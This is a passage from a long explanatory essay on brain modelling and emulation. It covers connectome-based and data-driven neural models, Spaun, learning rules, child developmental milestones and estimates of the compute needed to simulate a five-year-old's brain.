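Lueckmann and colleagues identified what had gone wrong by comparing the program with the simulated fish's true circuit. In that circuit, units at a later stage of visual processing take their input from an earlier stage. The program missed most of those connections and contained false ones among the later units, so it used a kind of memory in place of the visual input that the simulated fish uses.

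The researchers then repeated the search, this time specifying which connections exist, how the circuit is layered and what role the sensory inputs play, but not the connection strengths. The best new program handled the unfamiliar pattern far better than the first. It also recovered which connections excite and which inhibit, along with their relative strengths, and its error in the effective connections was less than a thirtieth of the first program's.

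A forecasting benchmark that leaves out sensory input can rank the correct model below a trivial guess. In a further test, Lueckmann and colleagues ran the true circuit without its visual input. It predicted worse than assuming that activity would stay at its recent average, because the circuit's activity dies away without constant input from the eyes. When they restored the input, the error fell almost to zero.

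These results are encouraging for connectomes, but the simulated fish is an easy case. It has only 36 units, while the ZAPBench recording has 71,721 neurons. The researchers could record every unit, and the wiring diagram leaves nothing out. When Randi and colleagues also fitted the strengths of known connections in the real worm, the predictions remained poor, partly because some signals travel outside the wiring. Zebrafish also have neuropeptides, which can carry such signals.

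#### Stimulating and silencing neurons

Lueckmann and colleagues recommend judging models mainly on unfamiliar stimuli and on perturbations, in which experimenters stimulate or silence neurons. They cite a 2025 study by Sourmpis and colleagues in which models with biological constraints predicted the effects of such interventions better than generic networks did. They also cite a 2017 study in which Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a microprocessor and failed to recover its logic, which engineers know completely.

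A model is less likely to pass a perturbation test by luck than a forecasting test, because perturbations disrupt the brain's usual patterns of activity. A network that has learned only that A and B occur together has no basis for predicting what happens when one occurs without the other. Passing still doesn't prove that the model is a faithful copy, since experimenters can try only a small fraction of the possible interventions. Randi's measurements make such tests possible for most pairs of neurons in the worm's head, but no comparable measurements exist for a whole vertebrate brain.

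### Pooling recordings from many animals

A single animal can supply only a few hours of data, so modellers increasingly train one network on recordings from many animals. Simeon and colleagues did this for the worm in 2024. Zanichelli and colleagues report training several types of network on combined recordings from 284 worms to predict the neurons' future activity. A recurrent network, in which units feed back into one another, gained the most from extra data. Each doubling of the data reduced its error by a factor of about 1.57.

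If that trend continued, multiplying the data by k would multiply the error by

k^(−0.65)

because 2^0.65 is about 1.57. Halving the error would take 2.9 times as much data, or about 820 worms. Reducing it tenfold would take 34 times as much, or nearly 10,000 worms with recordings of the same length. Automated laboratories could plausibly record that many. But the trend has to flatten somewhere, since part of the worm's activity is random, and the networks receive no information about what the worm senses or does. In the simulated fish, this was enough to make the true circuit look worse than a guess.

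#### The mouse visual cortex

In 2025, Eric Wang and colleagues published the best-known model of a mammal's neurons, trained on recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching film clips. According to Stanford's *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research* (2025), the model could predict how tens of thousands of neurons would respond to new videos and images. It also needed only a little data from a new mouse to predict that animal's responses, which means much of what it had learned applied to mice in general.

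The model can also predict anatomical features such as a neuron's type and location (Neuroscience News, *Digital Mouse Brain Twin Offers New Window Into Neural Function*). This result is more interesting than another low error because the researchers trained the model to predict activity, not anatomy. Cells of the same type presumably respond to images in similar ways, and the model's description of each cell reflects those similarities. So a model fitted to activity can contain some information about the brain's structure, but this doesn't show that it computes its predictions the way the cortex does.

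The model also covers much less than "digital twin" suggests. It represents tens of thousands of neurons, less than 0.2% of those in a mouse's brain, all in areas that process vision. The mice were recorded watching films, which uses those areas for only one of their functions, and the recordings don't show how the cortex changes as a mouse learns over months.

Several groups are now building broader models. Stanford's *The Enigma Project* describes networks of about a billion parameters that combine what an animal sees, what its neurons do and how it behaves. *CalM* (2026) uses recordings of 273,770 neurons in six brain regions from mice that had to navigate and make decisions. But those neurons come from 286 sessions with eight mice, an average of about 960 per session. Each mouse had about 36 sessions, so the total may well count some cells more than once. Such data give a network many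 small samples of activity, but no recording of the whole brain at once.

*CAPT* (2026) aims for a model that transfers between species and between laboratories. Its data include 15 zebrafish sessions with about 33,000 neurons each. If transfer between species works well, it might help in modelling brains that are hard to record, although fish and mouse brains are poor substitutes for a human cortex.

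### Models of human brain scans

Models of healthy human brains have to rely on scans. Meta trained TRIBE v2 on functional MRI from more than 700 volunteers who looked at images and videos, listened to podcasts and read text. Meta says the model can predict brain responses to new tasks and languages, and in people whose scans it was not trained on. Meta is also a partner in the Digital Brain Project, an open research programme that drew 58 international applications, according to Rothschild Hospital Foundation's *The Digital Brain Project* (2026).

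Another group fitted a separate model to each person. Zhang (2026), in *近七千个“数字孪生脑”成功构建*, a Chinese news report, describes "digital twin brains" of 6,986 people aged 18 to 100 from 16 countries. Each twin has 90 connected regions, and the researchers adjusted its parameters until its simulated scan resembled a real scan of the person at rest. They used the fitted twins to estimate quantities such as the balance between excitation and inhibition, which differed between healthy people and patients with dementia. They next plan to test whether a twin can predict how the person's brain will change over time or after a treatment. The models are useful for comparing groups of people, but they contain nothing at the scale of a cell, since an average region represents well over a hundred million neurons.

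#### Stanford's digital twin

The Stanford Digital Brain Project started in November 2026. It plans to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging data from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours per person, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The venture capitalist Mark Stevens, his wife Mary Stevens and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are funding it, but Stanford would not disclose the amount. *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026) reports that in November the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants.

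The project combines two kinds of scan because neither records both the location and the timing of brain activity precisely. A 7-tesla MRI scanner locates activity to within about a millimetre, but it measures blood oxygen, which changes too slowly to show the timing of signals. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) uses a helmet of sensors to detect the magnetic fields of active neurons. It times activity to the millisecond but locates it much less precisely.

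Even combined, brain-scanning methods fall far short of single-cell recording. The cubic millimetre of human cortex that researchers have mapped contains about 16,000 neurons, so one measurement from a millimetre-scale scan averages over roughly that many. If half of them stopped firing while the other half doubled their firing, the scan might barely change, even though the signals reaching the rest of the brain would be very different. A microscope that recorded each neuron individually would show the change.

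The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute hopes to get around this limit. Its "super-resolution" hypothesis is that a model which has to match both kinds of scan, along with detailed behaviour, will reveal activity at a finer scale than either scan can, and will rival recordings from inside the skull. The idea is not absurd, since several blurred views of one object can sometimes yield a sharper picture. But the sharper picture depends on assumptions about the object, and a rough count shows how much those assumptions would have to supply. If all 140 hours went to MRI, with one image a second and a million voxels per image, the scanner would produce

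140 × 3,600 × 10⁶ ≈ 5 × 10¹¹

measurements of one person's brain, which has at least 10¹⁴ synapses. That is at most one measurement for every 200 synapses, and neighbouring voxels and successive images largely repeat each other. As with the Fudan model's fit to scans, a good match would leave almost everything about individual cells open.

Researchers could test the hypothesis by comparing the model's fine-scale predictions with recordings from patients who already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The published plan is to test the model on conditions it hasn't seen, on other groups' data and against simpler baselines. These are sensible tests of prediction, and ZAPBench shows why the baselines are essential. But no single test would show that the model works as a brain does.

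Stanford's researchers also want to predict the effects of interventions. Daniel Yamins, one of the project's scientists, told Chan that they want to know where to disturb a diseased brain to make it healthy. Predicting such effects would be a stronger test of the model than forecasting, and success would help medicine even if the model contained nothing like neurons.

The Transmitter reports that the project's scientific usefulness and feasibility are still in question, and neuroscientists disagree about the whole approach. *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that brain models will keep improving with more data, as language models did. In an exchange published the same month, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated whether a model that predicts brain activity also helps explain it, and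 whether an explanation has to include the body.

Copying a child's brain this way would also be difficult in practice, because few five-year-olds would lie still in a scanner for even one of those 140 hours, and the brain would change noticeably before the recordings were complete.

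## Brain models built to perform tasks

CerebroSim has as many neurons as a human brain but performs no task. Other modellers start from a task and arrange spiking neurons to perform it. Their models are much smaller, but they come closest to cognition, because researchers can give them a problem and check the answer.

### Spaun

*A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (Eliasmith, 2012) describes the best-known example, Spaun (Semantic Pointer Architecture Unified Network), which Eliasmith built with six colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada. Spaun has 2.5 million simple spiking neurons, in groups that represent areas of the cortex and the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. Its only input is a series of 28-by-28-pixel images, and its only output is the movement of a simulated arm, with realistic mass and inertia, that draws the answers.

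The experimenter selects a task by showing the network the letter A and a number from 0 to 7. The same network performs all eight tasks, in any order, without adjustments between them.

| Task | Input | Correct output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | a handwritten digit | the digit in the same style | — |
| Recognition | a handwritten digit | the digit in Spaun's own writing | 94% correct (people about 98%) |
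| Learning from reward | a reward or none after each guess | whichever of three choices pays best | adapts when the odds change |
| List memory | a list of digits | the same list in order | errors resemble people's |
| Counting | a starting number and a number of steps | the final number | reaction times resemble people's |
| Questions | a list and a question about it | a digit or its position | a new prediction about human errors |
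| Finding a rule | 0074 → 74; 0024 → 24; 0014 → ? | 14 | the first neural model to do it |
| Reasoning | 1 2 3; 5 6 7; 3 4 ? | 5 | 88% correct, adjusted (people 89%) |

### Calculating the connection weights

Spaun's builders calculated its connection strengths with the Neural Engineering Framework, rather than taking them from a brain map or training them on recordings. Stewart (2012) calls the framework a "neural compiler" in *A Technical Overview of the Neural Engineering Framework*. The designer chooses the neurons' properties, the quantities they represent and the function they should compute, and the software solves for the connection strengths.

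A group of neurons represents a number x through its firing rates. Each neuron i has a tuning curve a_i(x), which gives its firing rate for every value of x. To read a function f(x) from the group, the software multiplies each neuron's activity by a decoding weight d_i and adds up the results. It chooses the weights that make the squared error as small as possible over many sample values of x:

error = Σ_x [ f(x) − Σ_i d_i·a_i(x) ]²

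Suppose that one neuron fires 100x times a second when x is positive and is otherwise silent, while another fires −100x times a second when x is negative. Then

x = 0.01·a₁ − 0.01·a₂

|x| = 0.01·a₁ + 0.01·a₂

If x is −0.6, the neurons fire 0 and 60 times a second, and the two formulas give −0.6 and 0.6. Both formulas use the same spikes with different weights. A curved function such as x² needs more neurons with different thresholds. Nengo's *NEF summary*, a tutorial for the software that runs Spaun, demonstrates this with a fluctuating signal and shows that accuracy improves with more neurons.

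To send the result to another group, the software combines each decoding weight with the tuning of the receiving neuron:

w_ij = d_i·e_j·g_j

Here w_ij is the strength of the connection from neuron i to neuron j. The number e_j is +1 if neuron j fires more as its input rises and −1 if it fires more as its input falls, and g_j is the neuron's sensitivity. A group can also send its value back to itself, so that the value persists after the input stops. This gives the model a short-term memory.

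### From an image to a drawn answer

In Spaun, the groups mostly represent vectors (lists of numbers) rather than single numbers. The list-memory task shows how Spaun uses these vectors. Suppose the digits are 4, 7 and 2.

1. The images "A" and "3" cause the basal ganglia to put the network into its storage state.
2. Each digit appears for 150 milliseconds, followed by a blank of the same length. The visual areas compress its 784 pixels into a vector of about 50 numbers.
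3. Another group converts this vector, which still reflects the handwriting, into a standard vector for the concept, such as SEVEN.
4. The network binds the concept to its place in the list and adds the result to a memory in the frontal cortex, which ends up holding M = FOUR⊗P1 + SEVEN⊗P2 + TWO⊗P3.
5. A question mark causes the basal ganglia to reroute the signals for recall. The network extracts the item at each position in turn.
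6. The motor areas turn each recovered concept into a path for the pen and then into forces at the arm's joints.

The symbol ⊗ stands for circular convolution, which combines two vectors into a third of the same length:

(a⊗b)_k = Σ_j a_j·b_(k−j)

with the positions wrapping round at the end. Convolving M with a rearranged copy of P2 approximately undoes the binding and gives SEVEN plus noise from the other items. The memory therefore takes up no more space as the list grows, but each extra item adds noise. When Spaun cannot recover a digit, it draws a horizontal line and continues with the next one.

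### Comparison with people, and speed

Spaun, like people, remembers the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. Eliasmith's team generated 40 versions of the model with randomly chosen neuron properties, as a stand-in for 40 volunteers, and tested them on lists of four to seven digits. The human average fell within the model's 95% confidence interval at 17 of the 22 positions in these lists. The team did not tune the model to these data. Its timing depends on four constants, which they took from measurements of neurotransmitters.

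The other comparisons are less exact. The 98% figure for human digit recognition comes from a study that used a different set of handwritten digits. The reasoning task is modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard intelligence test, but the human score of 89% covers only the 5 of the test's 36 problems that require the kind of rule Spaun can find. Spaun's score of 88% therefore doesn't mean it would match people on the whole test.

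The original model ran extremely slowly. According to Mundy, in *Real time Spaun on SpiNNaker*, each simulated second took 2.5 hours on a large computer cluster, a slowdown of 9,000. The Fudan model, with 34,000 times as many neurons, had a slowdown of about 100. Spaun's problem was not a shortage of arithmetic. Slides from BCS (2013), the British computing society, assume 500 inputs per neuron and firing rates of about 100 spikes per second, which is far above the brain's average:

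2.5 × 10⁶ neurons × 500 inputs × 100 spikes per second ≈ 1.25 × 10¹¹ events per second.

Even at 100 FLOP per event, this is about 10¹³ FLOP/s, a tenth of what one V100 chip can do. Mundy reorganised the calculation for SpiNNaker, a computer with many small processors designed for spiking networks, and cut the processors needed for one central component to a twentieth. He concluded from this that the whole model could run in real time.

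### What the larger version added

*Spaun 2.0*, Choo's 2018 thesis, describes a version of Spaun with about 6.6 million neurons that performs 12 tasks. It processes colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, and its arm adapts to unfamiliar forces. *How to build a brain*, a 2023 talk by Eliasmith about the same model, gives 6.3 million neurons and 20 billion connections, up from 7.5 billion. The model can sort images into 1,000 categories, though less accurately than the best conventional networks.

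The most interesting addition is the ability to follow instructions. An experimenter can specify an arbitrary rule, such as drawing an 8 whenever a police car appears, or chain several steps together. In one demonstration, the model inferred from examples that it should add two, answered a question about a separate list, and then applied the rule to that list.

Spaun is good evidence that a few million spiking neurons can switch quickly among several cognitive tasks using shared circuits. It is much weaker evidence about how a brain acquires such abilities, because Spaun's designers built them in. They decided that the model would have a memory for lists, how that memory would encode position, and when the basal ganglia would open it. Even in the instruction task, the model combines operations it already has.

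Eliasmith acknowledges that the 2012 model, Spaun, cannot learn a completely new task and that its concepts are largely limited to the digits 0 to 9. He writes that it has "little to say" about how such a system develops from birth. Spaun does work out new patterns in the reasoning task, but it holds them in its neurons' activity. Its synapses change only when it learns from reward. These changes don't damage its other seven abilities, which is a small success, since a child also has to learn new things without losing old ones.

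Spaun may also use groups of neurons for work that a brain does in single neurons. People's Daily Online's *Chinese team reveals how brain neurons support flexible decision-making* (2026) describes a study in *Science* which found that single neurons compare information about a rule with sensory information. Spaun's point neurons only add up their inputs, so Spaun needs a group of them for any such comparison. Eliasmith says his group has used much more detailed neurons in small parts of the model.

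### Models that learn

Nearly all modern AI systems learn by gradient descent. The program measures the error E at the network's output, calculates how a small change in each weight w would affect it, and moves every weight in the direction that reduces the error:

Δw = −η·∂E/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. For a weight deep inside the network, this calculation depends on every connection between it and the output. A real synapse has no obvious access to that information. The learning rules that biologists have observed depend mainly on what is available at the synapse, such as the timing of spikes on either side, sometimes together with a widely broadcast signal such as dopamine.

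Biologists are still discovering learning rules. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity works over tens of milliseconds, but Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience* (2026) describes a mechanism that links events further apart in time. A model that uses only the older rule would probably need repetition to learn what a child can learn from one experience.

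The strongest recent example of a brain-like model that learns a task simulates the cortex and the striatum, the input region of the basal ganglia. Pathak, Brincat and colleagues built its circuits from known anatomy and physiology (*Biomimetic model of corticostriatal micro-assemblies discovers a neural code*, 2025). The model learned to sort patterns of dots into two groups, as macaques had done in a 2014 experiment. Digital Watch's *New AI brain model mirrors lab animal behaviour without using animal data* reports that its accuracy and variability matched the macaques', although the researchers had not trained it on animal data.

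Some of the model's neurons became active before it made a mistake. According to MIT News, the team first took them for a quirk of the model, then found the same kind of neuron in the old macaque recordings, where nobody had noticed it. This is better evidence for the model than a match to known results it had been tuned to reproduce. Still, sorting dots into two groups is a single narrow task, and the researchers chose which brain regions to include and how to connect them. They have since added more regions so that the model can handle a wider range of tasks.

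Other spiking models learn with even less guidance but also do less. In *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model of the primate visual pathway*, Stringer (2026) showed a network collections of simple shapes, without labels, and let spike-timing-dependent plasticity change its synapses. Individual neurons came to respond to particular features, and groups of them fired in repeating sequences that encoded which features belonged together. The network makes no decisions about the shapes. *Spiking Neural Models for Decision-Making Tasks with Learning* (2025) describes a network that learns which response to give using only local mechanisms, and also models reaction times. The paper proves under what conditions the network's choices will be accurate.

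Eligibility propagation, or e-prop, lies between the biological rules and gradient descent. Each synapse keeps a fading record, called an eligibility trace, of its recent part in the activity of the receiving neuron. When a signal about the error arrives, the synapse changes in proportion to both:

Δw = −η·Σ_t (error signal at time t) × (eligibility trace at time t)

The trace is local and biologically plausible, but the rule only approximates gradient descent, and someone still has to define the error. Earlier e-prop networks had about a hundredth as many neurons as a cortical microcircuit, a small block of tissue that many neuroscientists treat as the cortex's basic unit. *Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks* (2025) describes a version that scales to millions of neurons, about as many as Spaun has. This removes a computing obstacle, but a larger network will not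 necessarily learn harder tasks.

Researchers are also looking for ways a brain might approximate gradient descent. The standard algorithm sends errors backwards through connections exactly as strong as the forward ones, but real synapses carry signals one way and have no known means of copying each other's strength. The University of Bern's *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026) describes a rule that uses random fluctuations in activity to reveal mismatches between forward and backward connections, so that distant synapses can align without communicating directly.

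Models trained by gradient descent can resemble a brain even if the brain learns in another way. MIT's *How visual learning happens in the brain* describes artificial networks that researchers had matched to a high-level visual area in monkeys and trained by gradient descent to recognise the same objects as the monkeys. Only some of the networks learned as the monkeys did. In those, the stage corresponding to that visual area changed in much the same way as the area itself. This is evidence that the networks describe what changes during learning, but not that they describe how synapses cause the change.

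*NeuroLoom* (Patel, 2026) presents free software that may make it easier to check such models against real neurons. Researchers can use it to build small cortical circuits and compare them with the Allen Institute's recordings from mice. Its pilot model covers a piece of visual cortex, and separate examples cover plasticity and cognitive tasks.

### The embodied Turing test

All of these models perform tasks that their builders chose. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) proposes a much broader test, an embodied version of the Turing test. In Alan Turing's original test, from 1950, a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. In the embodied version, an artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes if its behaviour cannot be told apart from that of the living species. An artificial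 beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump between trees.

The proposed tests increase in difficulty, from worms and flies through fish and rodents to primates. Each model would control a realistic virtual body, and researchers would compare its behaviour with large sets of measurements from real animals. The tests could cover movement, memory over a lifetime, social behaviour and continual learning, all of which a model of a child would also need. Zador and colleagues expect the last step, from animal to human intelligence, to be comparatively small, because perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years and abstract thought in very little time. That is a conjecture, and language models have learned to converse without first being able to do what a mouse can do.

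The test measures only behaviour, so a model could pass it without working the way a brain does. The researcher Aran Nayebi has argued, in an interview with The Transmitter, that models should also have to show patterns of activity similar to the brain's. A brain emulation would have to meet both requirements.

In 2023 Zador and colleagues wrote that no AI system was close to passing the test, and no brain model appears to have taken the full test for any species since. Zanichelli and colleagues found in 2025 that the field had no standard way to evaluate emulations, and called for one that includes behaviour in a body and responses to controlled interventions. Spaun has an arm, but its eye is fixed, so it cannot choose what to look at. BAAIWorm and Eon Systems' fly move around in virtual worlds, but their builders have demonstrated only a few of each animal's behaviours.

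## What a five-year-old can do and what simulating one would take

Nobody has written a test for a simulated child like the one Zador and colleagues proposed for animals. But psychologists and doctors have spent decades measuring what children can do at each age, so a modeller can replace the vague phrase "five-year-old level" with specific abilities to test for.

### Everyday abilities

The CDC, the main public health agency of the United States, publishes a checklist for parents and doctors. These are some of its items for age five:

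| Area | What most children do |
|---|---|
| Conversation | keep it going for more than three exchanges |
| Stories | tell one with at least two events, and answer questions about one they have just heard |
| Time | use words like "yesterday" and "tomorrow" |
| Numbers and letters | count to 10, name some numbers from 1 to 5, write some letters of their name |
| Attention | stay with an activity for 5 to 10 minutes (screen time doesn't count) |
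| Movement | hop on one foot, fasten some buttons |

The CDC picks milestones that at least 75% of children should reach by a given age, so a typical five-year-old can do more than these milestones require. The CDC's older list, *Important Milestones*, included some harder milestones for five-year-olds, such as counting ten or more objects, giving their name and address, drawing a person with at least six body parts and standing on one foot for ten seconds.

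Five-year-olds know thousands of words, though the total depends on what counts as knowing one. They can often pick up part of a new word's meaning after hearing it once or twice, which psychologists call fast mapping. Their memory for events is hard to reduce to one number. Retelling a story requires remembering it for minutes, and most five-year-olds can also describe a birthday or a trip from months before.

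### Understanding that people can be wrong

In a well-known test, a child hears a story about a boy called Maxi, who puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The experimenter then asks the child where Maxi will look for it. To answer "the cupboard", the child has to distinguish where Maxi thinks the chocolate is from where it really is. Psychologists call this false-belief reasoning and treat it as an important part of theory of mind, the ability to understand people in terms of what they want, think and feel.

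Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies with more than 4,000 children. They fitted a curve to p, the proportion of false-belief questions that children answered correctly:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −3.96 + 0.09 × age in months

The formula gives 50% correct answers at 44 months, 75% at 56 months and 81% at the fifth birthday. Nearly all the tests offered two possible answers, so a child who guessed would be right half the time. Children of two and a half are wrong about 80% of the time, because they usually answer that Maxi will look where the chocolate really is.

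This error would help test whether a model develops as a child does. The model should make the error consistently at a simulated age of two and a half and mostly stop by four. A model that went straight from guessing to correct answers might match a five-year-old's score without having developed like a child.

Some psychologists have argued that younger children do understand false beliefs but find the tests confusing. Wellman and colleagues checked this by comparing easier and harder versions. At the age when children got half the standard questions right, they got 66% right if someone had moved the chocolate to trick Maxi, and 68% if the chocolate was no longer in either place. But such changes raised the odds of a correct answer by a similar factor at every age, and even the easiest combination did not bring the youngest children reliably above chance. Wellman and colleagues conclude that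 children's understanding itself changes. Later experiments that track where infants look have reopened the debate, but their results are mixed.

Children in different countries reach this point at different ages. At the age when American children answer 50% of the questions correctly, Australian children answer 69% correctly and Japanese children 40%. If the ratios between their odds stay the same and American children follow the overall curve, five-year-olds answer about 91% correctly in Australia, 81% in the United States and 74% in Japan. The order of development varies much less. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that children everywhere go from answering consistently wrong to consistently right, usually before they start school. Wellman's data include Baka hunter-gatherers in Africa and Quechua-speaking children in Peru.

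### Switching rules and waiting

Self-control includes being able to drop a rule that no longer applies. In the Dimensional Change Card Sort, a child sorts pictures such as red rabbits and blue boats by one feature and then by another, for example by colour and then by shape. Three-year-olds tend to keep using the old rule. *Age Three*, a 2024 paper on cognitive flexibility, lists at least six competing explanations for this error.

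*Development of reference assignment in children* reports that only 5 of 20 three-year-olds successfully switched to a new card-sorting rule, compared with 16 of 24 five-year-olds, whose average age was about five and a half. After the rule changed, 93% of the children sorted either every card correctly or every card wrongly, so few made only occasional slips. Details of the procedure, such as how the experimenter labels the pictures, may also affect the results. *A meta-analysis of the Dimensional Change Card Sort* examines such factors across 69 reports.

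A child's ability to wait is harder to measure. *Executive Function in Preschool Children* (2011) reports on 151 children, aged two and a half to four and a half, who were tested twice on the same day. Some tasks gave the child two conflicting rules, and others required the child to wait, with or without a reward. Scores were acceptably repeatable on every task except waiting without a reward, so a single score on that kind of task would be weak evidence about a child or a machine.

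### What the tests miss

A third of the five-year-olds failed the card sort, and the average five-year-old gets about one false-belief question in five wrong. A child who never failed would be unusual, so a system does not have to pass every test to be at a five-year-old's level.

Each test also measures only one or two abilities for a few minutes, while a child combines all of them. She can follow a story, object to the ending, walk across the room to fetch a different book and remember the next day which one she liked. A reasonable standard for a five-year-old-level mind is therefore a single system that does about as well as children across the whole range of abilities, and can also learn a new game or a new person's name from a few examples and remember it a week later. Testing that memory requires a second session.

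### The brain at five

A five-year-old's brain has about 90% of the volume of an adult's, up from a quarter at birth, according to *Brain Growth in the First Five Years of Life*, a teaching module from I-LABS, an institute at the University of Washington.

Most of the later growth is in white matter, the bundles of insulated axons that connect distant regions. *Brain charts for the human lifespan* (Bethlehem, Seidlitz and colleagues, 2022) produced growth curves from 123,984 scans of about 101,000 people. The grey matter of the cortex, which contains its cell bodies and most of its synapses, peaks in volume at 5.9 years and then shrinks. White matter keeps growing until 28.7 years. The areas that process the senses mature first. Some cortical areas peak in volume at about two years, and others, mainly those that combine information from several sources, peak at about ten.

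Insulation makes signals travel faster, so the delays in an adult brain model would be wrong for a child.

#### Synapses

Researchers can count synapses directly only in tissue from people who have died. In *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex* (1979), the neurologist Peter Huttenlocher counted them in one layer of the frontal cortex of 21 people, from newborns to 90-year-olds. Newborns already had about as many synapses per cubic millimetre as adults, although the synapses looked immature. Density rose to about 50% above the adult average at one to two years, then fell between the ages of 2 and 16.

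*Sleep in the first 1,800 days of life* cites Huttenlocher's figure of 1.48 billion synapses per cubic millimetre for the whole period from six months to seven years. That is about a third more than the adult average of 1.1 billion.

Other sources disagree about when the peak comes and how high it is, probably partly because different parts of the cortex mature at different times. *In the Light of Evolution* (2014) puts the peak at around age five. *The synaptic hypothesis of schizophrenia version III* gives a fall of about 40% from childhood through adolescence, which would make childhood density about 1.7 times the later level.

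Both figures are uncertain. *Dendritic compartment-specific spine formation in layer 5 neurons underlies cortical circuit maturation*, published in 2026, points out that earlier studies mostly measured averages or short pieces of dendrite, so nobody has established how the density changes across whole neurons. Huttenlocher's absolute numbers are also hard to reconcile with newer ones. His adult density is about seven times that of the mapped sample of human temporal cortex, though the tissue and methods were different. His comparison between ages is probably more reliable than his absolute numbers because he used the same method throughout.

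#### Energy

In *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (2014), the anthropologist Christopher Kuzawa and his colleagues combined brain scans of glucose uptake with scans of brain volume. They found that the brain's glucose use peaks in childhood, when it equals 66% of the energy the body uses at rest. According to Northwestern University's *A Long Childhood Feeds the Hungry Human Brain* (2014), a five-year-old's brain uses twice as much glucose as an adult's. Kuzawa suggests that children grow slowly at this age because their bodies don't have enough energy to grow faster.

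Aronoff, Ragin and colleagues (2022), in *Why do humans undergo an adiposity rebound?*, give Kuzawa's peak as 146 grams of glucose a day for girls and 167 for boys, at 5.2 years. A gram of glucose releases about 15,600 joules when the body burns it completely, so a girl's brain would run on

146 g × 15,600 J/g ÷ 86,400 s ≈ 26 watts,

and a boy's on about 30. An adult's brain would use about half as much by the same measure.

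Aronoff and colleagues found a similar peak, at 5.6 years, when they measured blood flow to the brain, which closely follows glucose use. They scanned only 42 children, each once, so they could not follow any child's brain as it grew. They also had to anaesthetise or sedate the children aged five and under.

Other estimates of the peak are much lower. *Imaging insights of FDG-PET from neonates to infants*, a 2025 review, puts it at about 30% above the adult level, at around four years. Oxygen use also rises less than Kuzawa's figures for glucose use. *Glucose metabolism impairment as a hallmark of progressive myoclonus epilepsies* cites a finding that six-year-olds' brains use only 25% more oxygen than young adults'. If glucose use really doubles, much of the extra glucose must be used for something other than burning, such as building new tissue. *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited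 Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations* argues against that explanation. If that paper is right, at least one of the glucose and oxygen measurements must be wrong.

### Whether a child's brain is cheaper to simulate

The computing power needed to run a brain model depends on how many neurons and synapses it has and how often they signal, not on how much it has learned. So simulating a child's brain would not take less computing power just because a child knows less than an adult. CerebroSim needs a supercomputer even though its synapses are random and encode no knowledge.

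The biology gives two rough ways to adjust the adult estimate. One uses the number of synapses. With a third more synapses per cubic millimetre and 90% of the volume, a five-year-old would have

1.34 × 0.9 ≈ 1.2

times as many as an adult. The reduction for volume is probably too large, because the brain's missing tenth is mostly white matter, which contains few synapses. With the higher density and no reduction the ratio is 1.7. Both figures assume that the whole brain follows the pattern of the cortex, although most neurons are in the cerebellum.

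The other uses energy. If each signal takes as much energy in a child's brain as in an adult's, and signalling uses the same share of the total, then a child's brain, which uses 1.25 to 2 times the energy, sends 1.25 to 2 times as many signals. That may be too high. *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains* found that the energy used per synapse stays roughly constant as most brains develop. In two areas of the human cortex, however, it is two to three times the baseline from age three and a half until 12 to 15. The extra energy might go to more frequent spikes, which would add to the compute, or to growth and repair, which would add much less.

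The two ratios are alternative estimates of the same thing, so multiplying them would count the extra synapses twice. Together they suggest that a five-year-old's brain needs about 1.2 to 2 times as much compute as an adult's. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s then becomes about 1.2 × 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁷. This increase is tiny compared with the factor of 10,000 between the ends of the range. Plasticity would probably add more, because a child's brain forms and removes synapses quickly.

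A system that only has to match a child's abilities may still be smaller than one that has to match an adult's. A program that can count to ten and talk about a cat stuck in a tree may well be smaller than one that can also practise law. But five-year-olds already see, hear and move well, and those abilities occupy a large part of the brain. They are also excellent learners. Leaving out adult knowledge therefore might not make the system much smaller.

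### Copying a five-year-old

A copy of a child's brain would contain everything the child had learned, so its builders would not need to know how she learned to talk or what people said to her. They could also find serious errors quickly, because an accurate copy would be able to hold a conversation on its first day.

The difficulty is getting the data. A faithful copy needs one brain's connectome, the strength of each of its synapses and the chemical state of its cells, and that brain would have to come from a child who had died.

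Combining tissue from several children might be enough for a generic model, but five is a difficult age for this. Bethlehem and colleagues found that cortical grey matter volume varies most between people at about age four. The brain is also changing fast, with some areas past their peak and others still growing, so samples from a four-year-old and a six-year-old might not fit together.

A copy would also need rules of plasticity, at least from the age of five onwards. Without them, it might still answer the question about Maxi, because ongoing activity can hold a short story in mind for a minute. But it would not remember the experimenter the next day, and it could not develop beyond the five-year-old's knowledge it started with.

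### Growing one from a newborn

The other route is to simulate a newborn's brain and let it develop. This requires no map of a five-year-old's brain, and the instructions could in principle be much shorter than a connectome. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which at 2 bits each take up roughly 750 megabytes. A plain list of an adult brain's connections takes up about 450 terabytes, or 600,000 times as much. Whatever the genome doesn't specify has to come from the cell that contains it, from chance events during growth, and from experience.

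Nobody can yet calculate a brain from a genome, so the builders would have to start with a newborn brain. Its frontal cortex would already need synapses as dense as an adult's, and the brain would have to be wired well enough to see, cry and suck. The builders would also need rules for growth, because the brain more than triples in volume by the age of five. Synapses have to form and disappear at the right times in each area, and axons have to gain their insulation.

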